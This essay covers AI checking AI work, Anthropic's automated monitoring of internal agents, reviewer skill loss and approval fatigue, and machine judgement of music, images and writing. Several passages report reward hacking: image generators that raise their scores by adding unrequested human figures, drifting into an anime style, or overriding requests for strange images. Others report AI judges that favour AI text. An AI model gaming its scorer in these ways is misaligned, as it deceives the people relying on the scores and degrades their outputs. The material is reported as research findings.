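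Some of Anthropic's other evidence also depends on AI checking AI. Anthropic reports that Claude's success rate on the most open-ended coding tasks reached 76% in May 2026, up 50 percentage points in six months, but another copy of Claude decided which sessions had succeeded.

### Does verification have to stay human?

The model's bleakest predictions depend on people doing the checking. If machines can check most work reliably, human time no longer limits how much the economy can safely automate, and the loss of junior training matters much less.

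In some fields, people and programs can already check an AI's work. A program that checks formal proofs goes through every step according to fixed rules, so it doesn't reproduce the misconceptions of the AI that wrote the proof. Catalini and colleagues list mathematical proofs and protein folding as cases of easy verification, where people can confirm an answer without understanding how the machine found it. *HAIF* (2026), a framework for teams of people and AI, gives a similar example from ordinary programming, where a developer who could not write the best possible sorting algorithm can still verify that one works. When no available person can verify the output, it recommends tools such as automated tests and formal verification over a token human review.

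A review of this kind can even do harm. Suppose a system gets 95 cases out of 100 right, and a reviewer corrects three of its five mistakes but also overrules it in seven cases where it was right. Together they get 91 right, four fewer than the system alone. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026), citing earlier studies, concludes that unstructured human review of a stronger system makes the results worse while giving people false assurance. It recommends concentrating human attention where mistakes have serious consequences and where people demonstrably help.

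People can also learn a lot by checking only a small sample. If a reviewer examines 300 randomly chosen jobs and finds no mistakes, they can be about 95% confident that fewer than 1% of all the jobs are faulty, whether there are ten thousand jobs or a billion. Catalini and colleagues regard sampling as inevitable. It works well for product descriptions, where an occasional mistake does little harm, but badly for drug doses. A fault rate just under 1% in a million jobs still means nearly 10,000 faulty ones, and the sample does not show which ones they are.

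Machines have more trouble with the other half of verification, checking that the work is what people wanted. A proof checker can confirm that payroll software meets its specification, but someone still has to notice that the specification leaves out part-time staff. Better tools would therefore greatly shorten the human step but not remove it. If that step still took 0.1% of the original process time, the whole process could run up to 1,000 times as fast as before.

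### What Anthropic has seen

Clark went on leave in November 2025 and returned in late February 2026 to find that some colleagues had stopped writing code. Instead, they gave tasks to Claude, managed its work and checked the results. Clark describes a "verification layer" of people on top of a much larger "virtual organization" of AI systems. Claude also drafts many of the documents in which employees discuss strategy, so employees have been looking for ways to show how much of a text Claude wrote and how much a person endorses.

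This fits the model of Catalini, Hui and Wu well, but it isn't independent evidence for it. Clark mentions that economists were already developing such a theory, so he may have noticed what it had led him to expect. Anthropic is also unusual because it builds the agents, employs people keen to use them, and mostly produces software.

Anthropic says Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company added to its products and systems in May 2026 and more than 90% of its code contributions in September. Infobae points out that the company's filing does not define a contribution or disclose how much of the code is used without human changes.

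Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that Claude led 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February. Leading means that Claude can do most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. Claude led or collaborated closely with people in more than 90% of the work, but it was not fully autonomous in any area that Anthropic measured. According to Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work*, the company acknowledges the risk of using AI to evaluate AI work.

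So far the gains in speed have been much smaller than the gains in output. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026) reports that in August, when Claude was writing a large majority of the company's new code, Anthropic did not yet believe its research was going twice as fast as it would without AI. In the second quarter the typical engineer was adding eight times as much code a day as in 2024. If coding had become eight times faster and nothing else had changed, then by Amdahl's law the work overall would be less than twice as fast if coding had taken up less than 57% of it. Anthropic adds that lines of code almost certainly overstate the productivity gain, so the gap probably reflects both bottlenecks and code that matters less.

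Machines already do nearly all the routine monitoring of Anthropic's agents. In August, about 30,000 agents were running at any one time on the company's most-used internal platform, and an automated monitor checked each action before it took effect. A separate system flagged roughly 100,000 records of agent activity a week for further automated review, and about 50 of those reached a person. This monitoring checks for dangerous behaviour and does not assess the quality of the agents' research. Still, it shows that a company can keep people involved while they review only one in 2,000 of the flagged records.

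According to Infobae's *Claude ya escribe el 90% del código de Anthropic* (2026), Anthropic told investors that it does not expect to be able to safely let Claude build successive generations of leading models without meaningful human oversight or understanding, even if that becomes technically possible. The article does not specify how much people would have to oversee or understand.

### Checkers who lose their skills

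The missing junior loop concerns people who never learn to do the work. In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue that people who have learned it also get worse at checking it. They start from an irony of automation that the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described in 1983: the more a system does by itself, the less its operators practise, so they are least prepared when it fails and they have to take over.

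Mitchell and colleagues argue that agents make this worse because the same person has to pursue a goal, approve the agent's requests and follow plans and actions that appear faster than anyone can read them. After many harmless requests, people stop paying close attention to what they approve, a problem known as approval fatigue. Even experienced developers treat an agent's plan as a reliable description of what it will do and assume that code is correct if it passes its tests. These shortcuts save time and probably work most of the time, which makes them hard to give up.

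*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* is a position paper based on other people's research, including studies of older kinds of automation and of students writing essays. It gives good reasons to expect checking skills to fade, but doesn't estimate how quickly a programmer or an accountant would lose them. Its argument also matters for the model of Catalini, Hui and Wu, in which people keep up their experience by doing or practising the work and gain none from checking it. The model is about right if a lawyer approves contracts without paying much attention, but if reading fifty a week keeps the lawyer sharp, experience would decline more slowly than in the model.

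Mitchell and colleagues want developers to build deliberate pauses into agents, and employers to rotate reviewers and preserve their skills. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* recommends regular practice without AI, much as airline pilots practise flying by hand. All of this takes human time, and an extra hour of human work would lengthen the software team's job by 17% with the fast agents, compared with 1% before.

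The law can require a human step that a company would rather drop. The European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of AI systems it classes as high-risk. But Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026) find in *Regulating AI Agents* that many agents may fall outside that class, and that the oversight rules suit agents poorly because people build them to run largely on their own. The EU has also delayed the duties for high-risk systems until December 2027 or August 2028, depending on the type.

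### The "normal technology" reply

In *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in 2025, Princeton computer scientist Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that organisations will set the pace of change and that people will keep an important role in those organisations. They count electricity as a normal technology too, so they don't use "normal" to mean minor.

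Narayanan defended the view in *What will be left for us to work on?*, a July 2026 keynote at the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) in Seoul. He describes four stages: models gain new abilities, companies turn those abilities into products, early users learn how to work with the products, and finally whole organisations and industries restructure. He argues that the last stage takes decades and has not really started even in software.

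His main example is the electric factory. Factories once had a single large steam engine that drove all the machines through belts and gears. Owners who replaced the steam engine with an electric one gained little. The large gains came about 40 years later, after owners learned to put power wherever they needed it, arrange the building around the assembly line, and train and hire workers differently. In the same way, a company that gives its employees' old tasks to agents and changes nothing else will mostly discover new bottlenecks.

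This is a strong argument against inferring the speed of the economy from the speed of the models, but it is weaker as a forecast of how long the delay will last. Agents can plan a new workflow, write the software for it and train the staff, whereas electric motors could not help redesign a factory. Claude's share of Anthropic's code went from a few percent to more than 80% in about fifteen months. Narayanan could answer that this is only early adoption, but then it is hard to say what evidence from the next few years would count against him. He allows one exception, that self-improving AI systems could make the future very different from the past.

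Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, warn against treating bottlenecks as the end of the discussion. If clinical trials would delay the drugs that AI discovers, they ask whether testing could be faster, for example through computer simulation, and how regulators would have to change. This brings them closer to the forecasters of rapid change than the label "normal technology" suggests. Unlike those forecasters, they expect such reforms to take a long time and want institutions to keep working during the changes.

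In an interview that Kling (2026) quotes in *AI Links, 7/18/2026*, Narayanan predicts that AI will do every task that people can specify precisely, and that people will do the work between those tasks, such as deciding what to do next in a situation nobody has faced before. Catalini and colleagues also expect people to set goals and check results, but they think this arrangement is unstable because agents will learn more of the work while people get less practice at it. They and Narayanan disagree largely about whether AI will become good at work that people can't specify precisely.

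The evidence so far is mixed. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) analysed about 400,000 coding sessions and found that people typically made most of the decisions about what to do, while Claude made most of those about how to do it. Claude also did more work per instruction for people who knew more about the subject. Kapoor and colleagues see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on easily verified tasks and on open-ended ones. When they had leading agents attempt open-ended AI research, expert reviewers clearly rejected the resulting papers.

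Anthropic tested judgement more directly, using 129 moments from real research sessions when a researcher had taken a wrong turn. It showed Claude only what had happened up to that point and asked for the next step. A separate copy of Claude, which could see how the session turned out, then compared the model's suggestion with the researcher's choice. It preferred the suggestion 51% of the time for the best model of November 2025 and 64% for the best model of April 2026. In another 127 cases, where the researcher had made a strong choice, it preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time. A company deciding whether to keep a person in charge would have to know beforehand whether that person was about to choose badly or well.

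## How machines judge art and writing, and how well

Programs can't check that a song is good the way they can check every step of a formal proof. Developers who want a machine to rank songs, pictures or stories therefore train a preference model, which learns from human ratings or choices to predict which of several outputs people would prefer.

Suppose the record company with a million new songs builds a model to judge them. The company first pays listeners to hear songs in pairs and pick the better one. It then trains the model to give each song a score, adjusting it until the songs listeners picked usually score higher than the ones they passed over. The model can then score songs that nobody has heard, and the company can release those with the highest scores. The company can also use the scores to train its song generator, which makes the generator more likely to produce songs like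 those that scored well.

A common formula turns two scores, *a* and *b*, into the probability that people prefer song A to song B:

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(*a* − *b*))

Here e is about 2.718. If A scores 2 and B scores 1, the probability that a listener picks A is 1 / (1 + 0.37), or 73%. Equal scores give 50%, and a lead of two points gives 88%. If the listener in the first example picks B, which had a predicted chance of only 27%, training raises B's score and lowers A's.

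The formula puts all songs on a single line from worst to best. If A scores one point above B and B scores one point above C, the formula predicts that A will beat C 88% of the time, even if many listeners prefer C. The score also doesn't show who disagreed. A song that 73% of listeners love and the rest hate may get the same score as one that nearly everyone finds slightly better than its rival.

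### The LAION predictor

In 2022 LAION, a German non-profit that publishes free training data for AI, wanted to find the attractive images in its collection of nearly six billion captioned images from the web. Looking at each image for one second would take a person 781 years of full-time work, according to *Models All The Way Down*, Buschek and Thorp's investigation of the collection.

LAION's founder, Christoph Schuhmann, trained a model to predict how people would answer the question "How much do you like this image on a scale from 1 to 10?" The first version learned from only 4,000 rated images according to LAION's project page, or 5,000 according to Schuhmann (2022), *LAION-Aesthetics*. Another model, OpenAI's CLIP, first summarises the image as a list of numbers. The predictor then multiplies each number by a weight and adds up the results.

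The second version, which became widely used, was trained on 428,632 images. Taylor, Agnew and colleagues (2026) traced the sources of these images in *The Algorithmic Gaze of Image Quality Assessment*. About 60% were photographs from an English-language contest website, with an average of 210 ratings each, or about 54 million in all. Another 34% were AI-generated pictures rated by 294 AI enthusiasts, the 50 most active of whom supplied 87% of the ratings. The remaining 6% were images of logos rated by 18 volunteers. The AI pictures and logos had little more than one rating each, so one enthusiast's opinion could count for as much in training as the average opinion of 210 photographers.

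Schuhmann also tried more complex networks, some of which predicted the ratings slightly more accurately. He chose the simple one because he thought its top-ranked images looked best. The predictor then scored all 2.37 billion images with English captions.

| Minimum score | Images that passed | Share of the 2.37 billion |
|---|---|---|
| 4.5 | 1.2 billion | 51% |
| 4.75 | 939 million | 40% |
| 5 | 600 million | 25% |
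| 6 | 12 million | 0.5% |
| 6.25 | 3 million | 0.13% |
| 6.5 | 625,000 | 0.03% |

The developers of Stable Diffusion, an early and influential image generator, trained its first version on the 600 million images that scored 5 or more. Buschek and Thorp report that Midjourney used the same images to refine its own generator. A few hundred enthusiasts and a community of amateur photographers thus strongly influenced the pictures that millions of people generated.

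Taylor and colleagues ran the predictor on 249,351 images from the Metropolitan Museum of Art in New York to find out what kinds of art it scores highly. Only 177 images scored 6.5 or higher, and 132 of those were oil paintings or Japanese woodblock prints. No African, Oceanian, Native American, Egyptian or Islamic work scored that high. The medium may be part of the reason, since photographs of objects scored badly wherever the objects came from. Only one of 37,709 pieces of European sculpture and decorative art reached 6.5.

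In WikiArt, a collection of mostly Western and modern art, LAION's predictor gave a score of at least 6.5 to 208 of 214 pictures by Edouard Cortès, who painted pleasant Paris street scenes. Only one of 762 pictures by Picasso and none of 479 by Dalí scored that high. None of the 4,968 abstract paintings reached 6. In LAION's own collection, images whose captions mention women were more likely than average to reach 6.5, and those whose captions mention men or LGBTQ+ people were less likely.

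The photographs in the training data may well explain the preference for realism. Taylor and colleagues didn't test this directly by retraining the predictor on other people's ratings, but the results closely match the raters.

### AI judges of music, writing and design

Developers now often skip the special training and ask a general-purpose model which of two works is better. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski (2026), in *What Do Audio-Language Judges of Generated Music Listen For?*, had five open models of this kind rate 2,748 AI-generated clips that 14 music experts had already rated. Agreement is measured by a correlation that is 1 if two judges put the clips in the same order and 0 if their orders are unrelated. The models' correlations with the experts ranged from 0.11 to 0.31, while a single expert's correlation with the other experts was 0.61.

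Some of the models barely responded to the music when they compared clips. Music Flamingo picked whichever clip came second in 99% of pairs. When it rated single clips, its correlation with the experts varied between 0 and 0.25 depending on how the researchers worded its instructions. The best model, Qwen3-Omni, was steadier and agreed with the experts on 67% of pairs. It also reached a correlation of 0.67 on a different collection of songs, so results on one collection do little to predict results on another. All five models are small enough to run on one workstation, and the leading commercial models may do better.

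Special training makes models much better at predicting which songs people prefer. *MuseCritic* (2026) tested models on pairs of songs from which listeners had already chosen a favourite. Qwen3-Omni, without special training, predicted the choice 54% of the time, compared with 71% for a preference model trained on expert ratings. Three rival preference models also scored about 71%. The four may have similar scores because listeners disagree too often for any model to do much better, or just because the models learned from similar data.

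Results for writing vary even more. In *Beyond Correctness* (2025), 14 general-purpose models picked the piece of creative writing that people preferred 53.9% of the time, when guessing would give 50%. Preference models averaged 58.2%, but the best reached 81.8%. Skill at judging ordinary chatbot answers doesn't carry over well to judging writing. *AI-Slop to AI-Polish?* (2025) reports that a preference model with 93% accuracy on a standard test of such answers scored only 60.5% on writing quality.

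Spangher, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference*, studied how much of people's taste can be put into words. They collected 317 million human judgements of 2.8 million texts, including stories, jokes and academic papers. For each kind of text, they compared a model that used only written criteria, such as "rhythm holds when read aloud", with one that also learned directly from the texts and judgements. On short stories from the online forum Reddit, the written criteria ranked a popular story above an unpopular one 67% of the time, and the fully trained model did so 79% of the time. Correcting for clues unrelated to quality lowered the second figure to as little as 73%. The remaining gap means the trained model had learned something about readers' taste that the long list of criteria missed. Surprisingly, for jokes, written criteria captured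 about 85% of what the trained model could predict about popularity.

AI judges have also outperformed non-experts in a test of poetry evaluation. In *Can Large Language Models Outperform Non-Experts in Poetry Evaluation?*, Sawicki, Grześ and colleagues (2025) had Claude 3 Opus and GPT-4o, both now old models, assess 90 poems. The models' verdicts matched the standing of the venues where the poems had appeared more closely than the verdicts of non-expert human judges did. This is good evidence that the models could recognise what poetry editors select, but weaker evidence that they could judge quality, because editors also make mistakes.

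Design has been harder for machines to judge. In *TASTE* (2026), AI judges compared AI-generated graphic designs, and their choices matched the majority choice of five professional designers only 51 to 54% of the time. In *Do Multimodal Large Language Models Have Good Taste?*, Yao and Qiu gave five small models a psychological test in which they had to pick the better of two abstract designs, one of which had a deliberate flaw. The models were right 49.5% of the time, compared with about 70% for adults in 1979.

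### How far people agree among themselves

If 60% of people prefer one song to another, even a perfect model can correctly predict the next person's choice only 60% of the time. An AI judge's accuracy is therefore hard to interpret without knowing how often people agree with each other.

*Can Good Writing Be Generative?* (Chakrabarty and Dhillon, 2026) measured how much people agree when they judge fiction. The researchers had 28 writers, nearly all from American creative writing programmes, and three AI models imitate 50 well-known authors in short passages. The same writers and 131 members of the public then compared the passages without knowing which came from a machine, and no writer judged their own work. The researchers measured agreement with kappa, which is 0 when judges agree no more than they would by chance and 1 when they always agree. On writing quality, kappa was between 0.07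 and 0.22 for the public and between 0.41 and 0.67 for the writers. If both answers are equally common, two members of the public agree on only 54 to 61% of pairs, and two writers agree on about 71 to 84%.

A model that predicts 60% of the public's choices may be doing about as well as another member of the public would, while the same score against trained writers would be poor. But even experts don't always agree much. *Articulation Upper Bounds for Language Models* (2026) cites an analysis of 48 studies in which reviewers of scholarly manuscripts had an average kappa of 0.17.

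When the AI models worked from instructions and examples, the writers preferred the human passage in 83% of pairs, while the public preferred it in 44%. Members of the public tended to praise passages that flowed and were easy to follow, and the writers paid more attention to narrative voice and imagery. *The Reader is the Metric* (2025) finds similar types of reader and argues that the differences between them help explain why some studies rank AI fiction above human work and others rank it below.

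"Better than human" can therefore mean that a model predicts a panel's average verdict better than a single member does. This is achievable because averaging removes much of each person's inconsistency and a model can learn from thousands of averages. *A Tutorial on Generative Models for Music Audio* (2026) lists a music scorer whose correlation with experts' ratings of song structure is 0.82. A single expert achieved 0.61 on the clips in Modrzejewski and Radzikowski's study. The two figures come from different music and different questions, so they don't show that the scorer is the better judge, but a model could plausibly exceed 0.61 on the same clips.

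Such a model would still not have shown better taste than the panel, because its correlation with the experts would fall if it detected a real merit that all 14 had missed. Spangher and colleagues suggest that AI may never surpass people in fields such as creative writing, where quality depends on what a community of readers values. Supporters of superhuman criticism could reply that critics sometimes persuade a community to change its mind, and a machine might do the same. Testing this would mean checking over years whether people came to agree with the machine's verdicts as they got to know the works, and ruling out that they agreed because the machine was famous. Such a test would not settle whether a correct verdict amounts to appreciation.

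### Averages, exploits and sameness

Suppose half of a company's customers rate an abstract painting 9 and the other half rate it 2, while everyone rates a landscape 6. The painting averages 5.5, so if the company keeps only images that average 6 or more, it rejects the picture that half its customers prefer.

People seem to split in roughly this way. *The shape of individual differences in judgment* (2026) finds that people's tastes in art differ mainly in how much they prefer abstract to figurative work. *Modeling Art Evaluations from Comparative Judgments* (2026) reports that liking for abstract art was the hardest judgement to predict. The contest photographs used to train the LAION predictor came with the full spread of votes, and the researchers who collected them had noticed that unconventional photographs divided voters most. Schuhmann trained the predictor on the averages, so it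 never received information about how the votes were spread. A company could fix much of this by training a separate model for each kind of listener or viewer, if it had enough ratings from each.

Scores become harder to trust when developers train a generator to raise them. *Beyond VLM-Based Rewards*, a 2026 study of image generators, reports that the score and an independent measure of quality usually rise together at first. In the study, the independent measure then levelled off or fell as training went on. The generator had started to add human figures that nobody had asked for, because pictures with people in them scored higher, and it drifted towards an anime style. *Moment- and Power-Spectrum-Based Gaussianity Regularization for Text-to-Image Models* (2025) shows the same pattern with an aesthetic score, which kept rising while two other measures of the images got worse.

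The effect of optimising for a machine judge's scores depends on how good the generator already was. In *TuneJury* (2026), optimising for a music preference model brought a weak generator closer to real music but moved a stronger one further away. Combining several scorers only partly reduces exploitation of their flaws, according to *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning* (2026), though adding a model trained to spot visual flaws made the pictures considerably more realistic. Developers can correct these exploits, but only after people look at the pictures and notice them.

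Selecting by score makes works more alike, even without any exploit. Suppose 30% of the record company's million songs are jazz, and the preference model scores jazz half a point lower on average because fewer raters enjoy it. If scores within each style follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of one point, jazz makes up about 14% of the 100,000 highest-scoring songs and 7% of the top 1,000. A small bias therefore has a larger effect as machines produce more songs, because the company publishes a smaller share of them.

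*Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, lists reduced variety as a typical result of training image generators on such scores. *Position* (2025), a paper against universal standards of beauty in image generation, reports that generators sometimes override explicit requests for ugly or strange images. It also reports that preference models score historically important artworks far below AI images.

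Sameness isn't inevitable, however. Chakrabarty and Dhillon also trained GPT-4o separately on the complete works of each of 30 living authors, so that each version aimed at one writer's style instead of what most people like. The expert writers had preferred the human passage in 83% of pairs before this training, but preferred the AI's in 62% after it. Chakrabarty and Dhillon think the extra training may have removed the clichés and ornate phrasing by which experts had recognised machine prose. Each model imitated an existing author, so the experiment shows that machines can preserve variety, but not whether they can add to it.

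### Works unlike anything in the ratings

A preference model learns from people's ratings of existing works, so it may misjudge a work that would lead people to change their standards. In *Artificial Intelligence and Aesthetic Judgment*, Hullman, Holtzman and Gelman (2023) point out that new forms of art have repeatedly changed how people interpret art. A model trained on ratings from before such a change has no examples of the new standard.

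The LAION predictor probably gave Picasso low scores because of who supplied its ratings and what they rated. Novelty is a less likely explanation, because Cubism is more than a century old and many people could have told Schuhmann that they admired it.

Models can recognise some kinds of novelty. In *Death of the Novel(ty)* (2025), a language model rated how novel passages of writing were, and the odds that experts preferred a passage were 88% higher when it had a one-unit lead in that rating. Spangher and colleagues had two people examine texts that scored much higher with the fully trained model than with the written criteria, and novelty was among the qualities they noticed. But this novelty consists of fresh phrases and ideas within familiar forms. A model can learn that readers enjoy a surprising ending and still be unable to predict which strange new form they will love in 20 years.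 Human critics are often bad at this too, but their guesses vary, while companies that all use one model rely on the same guess.

### Are machines forming a taste of their own?

The designer Thelot (2026), in *Machinic Taste*, argues that machines are developing a taste that no longer depends on people. Social media platforms promote the images that attract the most views, likes and comments, and creators learn to make what the platforms promote, such as YouTube thumbnails with a huge face and huge text. Bots, which may now account for more than half of web traffic, can also view and like images. Thelot reasons that as their share grows, likes become a weaker measure of what people want, and image generators that learn from likes begin to serve machines. Thelot sees the strangeness of many AI images as the first sign of this change.

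Bot traffic is weak evidence of machines' taste. Many bots only copy pages for search engines and never click "like". Others are programmed to like whatever their owners choose, usually because someone has paid for the likes.

Human taste also explains much of what Thelot describes. The journalist Max Read discusses a test in which the blogger Scott Alexander asked readers to tell AI images from human art. They were right about 61% of the time, and their most common favourite was an AI-generated café scene. Read thinks people chose it because it is kitsch, fit for a dentist's office. In his view, AI images are made to please and people love kitsch. Read also describes an experiment by Brian Porter and Edouard Machery in which ordinary readers preferred AI poems to those of famous poets, partly because the AI poems were easier to understand.

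If machines had a taste of their own, different models should agree with one another and differ from people in consistent ways. In *Understanding Machine Taste*, Wang, Pan and colleagues (2026) tested whether models agree, using 373 songs and 278 music videos by 14 K-pop girl groups. Six versions of audio models ranked the songs by sound alone, and 28 versions of vision models ranked the videos without sound. The average correlation between two models was between 0.45 and 0.76 for videos, depending on the group, but only between −0.04 and 0.31 for songs.

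The models seem to share preferences in video but hardly at all in music. Many of the 28 vision models were different sizes of the same few designs, which makes their agreement less surprising, but models from separate developers also agreed. Their shared ranking isn't very different from human taste, because it correlated positively with the videos' YouTube views, more strongly for some groups than for others.

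Writing offers better evidence of a distinct machine taste, because AI judges tend to favour AI text. In *The Limits of Automatic Evaluation of Creativity in Large Language Models* (2026), people rated human and AI stories about equally on most of 11 qualities, while an AI judge strongly preferred the AI stories. *LitReview Arena* (2026) found an even larger gap for reviews of scientific literature. Experts ranked the human drafts first, but an AI judge gave them 310 points on Elo, the rating scale used in chess, and gave GPT-5.2's drafts 2,490. By Elo's formula, a human draft would beat a GPT-5.2 draft in about one comparison in 280,000.

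This bias could grow even without bots. If a developer uses an AI judge to train the next writing model, that model's prose moves towards what the judge favours, and a later judge that learns from this prose may favour it even more. Developers can interrupt this by regularly comparing the judge's choices with human readers' choices, but then they have to wait for people to read.

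## Whether judging a work is the same as appreciating it

Suppose developers corrected these faults and built a model that could judge any song in a few milliseconds, and do so better than the best critic. It would judge faster than critics, but someone who wants to hear a three-minute song would still need three minutes, and it is much less clear that the model would outperform that person at anything.

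Whether judging a work is the same as appreciating it depends on what the verdict is for. The organisers of a festival with ten places to fill need to know which of their 5,000 entries are best, but someone who puts on a favourite record in the evening already knows that it is good.

### Taking someone else's word for it

Philosophers argued about this long before AI existed. Immanuel Kant wrote in 1790 that if a man does not find a poem beautiful, a hundred voices praising it will not force him to agree. Richard Wollheim later stated the idea as the acquaintance principle, which holds that judgements of aesthetic value "must be based on first-hand experience of their objects" and that people can pass them on to one another only within very narrow limits (1980 wording, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Aesthetic Testimony*, 2024).

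In everyday cases the principle seems right. Someone who has never been to Portugal can say that Lisbon is its capital, but it sounds wrong to call Picasso's *Guernica* harrowing without having seen it. The problem is more obvious if the speaker adds "but I haven't seen it."

First-hand experience is harder to define. A good photograph reveals a lot about a painting, and some works offer nothing to look at. Tooming (2026), in *Layered Imaginative Acquaintance*, discusses an invisible sculpture that the Italian artist Salvatore Garau sold for $18,000 in 2021. Garau said it existed only in people's imaginations. Tooming argues that the conventions of an art form and the artist's intentions determine the proper way to experience a work. Sauchelli, in *In Defence of the Acquaintance Principle in Aesthetics*, also thinks the principle survives such cases if it is suitably qualified.

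It is unclear whether a preference model's score meets Wollheim's principle. The model processes the whole song, unlike someone who has only read the reviews, but its score comes from how people rated other songs. It is a little like Kate, a filmgoer invented by the philosopher C. Thi Nguyen, who calls *Justice League* boring without having seen it because the studio's earlier superhero films bored her. Unlike Kate, though, the model generalises from other people's reactions. If the principle requires felt experience, even an accurate score is a prediction and not an aesthetic judgement in Wollheim's sense.

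The debate about aesthetic testimony is over whether a person may adopt someone else's verdict without hearing the reasons for it. Pessimists say no. Some think testimony cannot give anyone knowledge of beauty, while others think it can but that relying on it breaks some further rule. Optimists say adopting a verdict this way is sometimes fine, and they can point out that people accept that lost works were great because those who knew them said so. People also spend a lot of time and money on films and exhibitions that critics have praised, which would be strange if they had learned nothing from the critics.

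Two of the reasons for caution apply differently to machines. Aaron Meskin argues that people are often unreliable about art because of snobbery or poor education. A model has no social standing to protect, although it may have learned from raters who did. Rebecca Wallbank argues that the problem is telling how reliable an adviser is. If a listener and a critic agree about twenty songs, that shows they share a taste, but not that their taste is good. The problem is worse with a judge that is supposed to be better than any human, because when it disagrees with people, it is hard to tell whether it noticed something they missed or is just wrong.

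Optimists and pessimists agree that accepting testimony about a work is not the same as appreciating it. Meskin, an optimist, accepts that testimony may never provide aesthetic experience or appreciation. The couple who chose their wedding song from a ranking may or may not be entitled to believe that it is beautiful, but they have to listen to it to appreciate it.

### Nguyen's comparison with games

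In *Autonomy and Aesthetic Engagement*, Nguyen tries to explain two facts that seem to conflict. People try hard to judge art correctly. They reread books, argue over details and expect each other to give reasons. Yet they don't simply adopt an expert's opinion of a Thelonious Monk recording, even though deferring to experts would often give them better opinions. They do take whatever pills their doctor prescribes, and if they mainly wanted correct opinions about music, they should treat the jazz expert the same way.

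Nguyen next separates the goal of an activity from its purpose. When he goes rock climbing, his goal is to reach the top, but his purpose is to relax, so it doesn't matter whether he gets there as long as trying has cleared his head. He and his spouse both play board games to win, yet neither studies strategy guides without the other, because the games would be dull if one of them became much better. They try to win for the sake of the contest, unlike a professional gambler, who plays for the sake of winning.

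Nguyen argues that appreciation works in the same way. A listener aims at a correct judgement, but the value lies mainly in the listening, the noticing and the changes of mind along the way. The aim still matters because a listener who didn't care about being right could stop at the first pleasant thought and never find out what is in the music. Refusing to borrow a verdict makes the listener pay attention to the particular piece, much as the free climber's rule against pulling on the rope makes the climber pay attention to the particular rock. Someone who defers to another person's verdict may reach the correct judgement but misses most of the value of appreciation.

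If Nguyen is right, speed is no advantage in appreciating a work. A model that judges a half-hour string quartet in five milliseconds is 360,000 times faster than a person who listens to it, but the person wanted to spend that half hour listening.

Better verdicts could even do some harm. Nguyen imagines scholars publishing an analysis of James Joyce's *Ulysses* that settles every question about the book. He would be sad and would not want to read it, although he would welcome a book that settled the main questions of ethics. A superhuman critic could write such an analysis of every novel within a day of its publication, and readers who didn't want to know the answers might find them hard to avoid.

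Nguyen also argues that first-hand experience is not enough. His example is Brandon, who goes round museums with an audio guide, looking at every painting it mentions and nothing else. Brandon finds every detail and accepts the guide's opinion only once he can see what it means. He satisfies the acquaintance principle, but Nguyen thinks his aesthetic life is poorer than Kate's, because she thinks for herself, even if she sometimes says too much about films she hasn't seen.

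An AI guide that knows every painting and is always available could make it very easy to live like Brandon. It could also point out a rhythm that a listener has missed and let the listener decide what the rhythm adds, as good critics do. Nguyen cares whether advice ends people's engagement with a work or prolongs it. If two friends disagree about the film *Paprika*, looking up that 83% of critics liked it ends the conversation, while reading a good essay about the film and watching it again keeps the conversation going.

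The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy raises two difficulties. If prolonged engagement is what matters, judging for oneself is only a means to it. And deferring doesn't have to cut engagement short, since a nervous beginner who accepts that Mozart is magnificent may listen to more Mozart as a result. Nguyen could reply that people look less carefully once they think they have the answer. This psychological claim is plausible, but he supports his view with examples, not experiments.

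He may also not need the comparison with games. A person can want to appreciate a quartet without taking up a goal for the sake of the struggle. Hearing the quartet accurately is part of appreciating it, just as seeing clearly is part of enjoying a view. The conclusion about speed would still hold on this simpler account, because accepting another's verdict would not be appreciation either.

In a later paper, *Art as a Shelter from Science* (2023), Nguyen says that people could use aesthetic testimony but have adopted a social norm against it. If so, they can also drop the norm, and they are more likely to do so when good verdicts are free and instant.

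### When someone needs the verdict

Nguyen limits his argument to appreciation. An art historian tracing how a style spread between countries should sometimes defer to a colleague about whether a painting has that style, because the historian wants correct facts. Editors are in the same position for part of their work.

Speed is a great advantage to, say, a magazine that receives 5,000 stories a year and has room for 50. At 20 minutes a story, an editor would need about 1,670 hours to read them all, most of a working year. If a model picks out the 200 most promising, the editor can read those in 67 hours, and most of the writers get an answer the next day.

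The value of the arrangement depends on which stories the model leaves out. If 50 of the 5,000 deserve to appear and the model's 200 include 45 of them, the editor loses five good stories and saves 1,600 hours. If the 200 include only 25, the magazine loses half its best material, quite possibly the half least like what people have enjoyed before. Models' results on creative writing vary so much that an editor would have to test a particular model on old submissions to see how many good stories it misses.

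An editor who defers to an agent may also lose some skill, as can anyone who checks work they no longer do. Some philosophers compare this to giving a child a calculator instead of letting the child work out the sum.

A curator's choices are harder to hand over, because they are only partly predictions. In *Artt in the Age of Artifficial Intelligence*, the game designer Frank Lantz describes art as a project in which each work responds to others, and taste as always developing. People sometimes decide to like a thing because they want to be the kind of person who likes it. A curator who hangs two forgotten painters side by side may know that visitors would rate them low today and hope that the exhibition will change that. A machine could suggest the same pairing, but she could not decide whether to go ahead just from a forecast of visitors' present ratings.

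Scott Alexander, whose test of AI images Lantz was discussing, takes the opposite view in *Contra Everyone On Taste*. He thinks talk of context lets people confuse the delight a work gives with its novelty, its reputation and current fashion. He wants at least some restaurant critics to eat blindfolded, without knowing where each dish came from, because they might discover that a family restaurant makes a better steak than a famous one. He also asks why a visitor who felt awe in front of a statue should disown that feeling after reading that the statue was mass-produced in the 1990s.

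A fast machine judge would suit Alexander's purpose well because it could search millions of unlabelled works by unknown people, although it would share its raters' prejudices. But Alexander values such discoveries for the awe or joy that people then feel. He and Lantz disagree about what good taste responds to, and neither gives any reason to think a machine's verdict could replace a person's response to the work.

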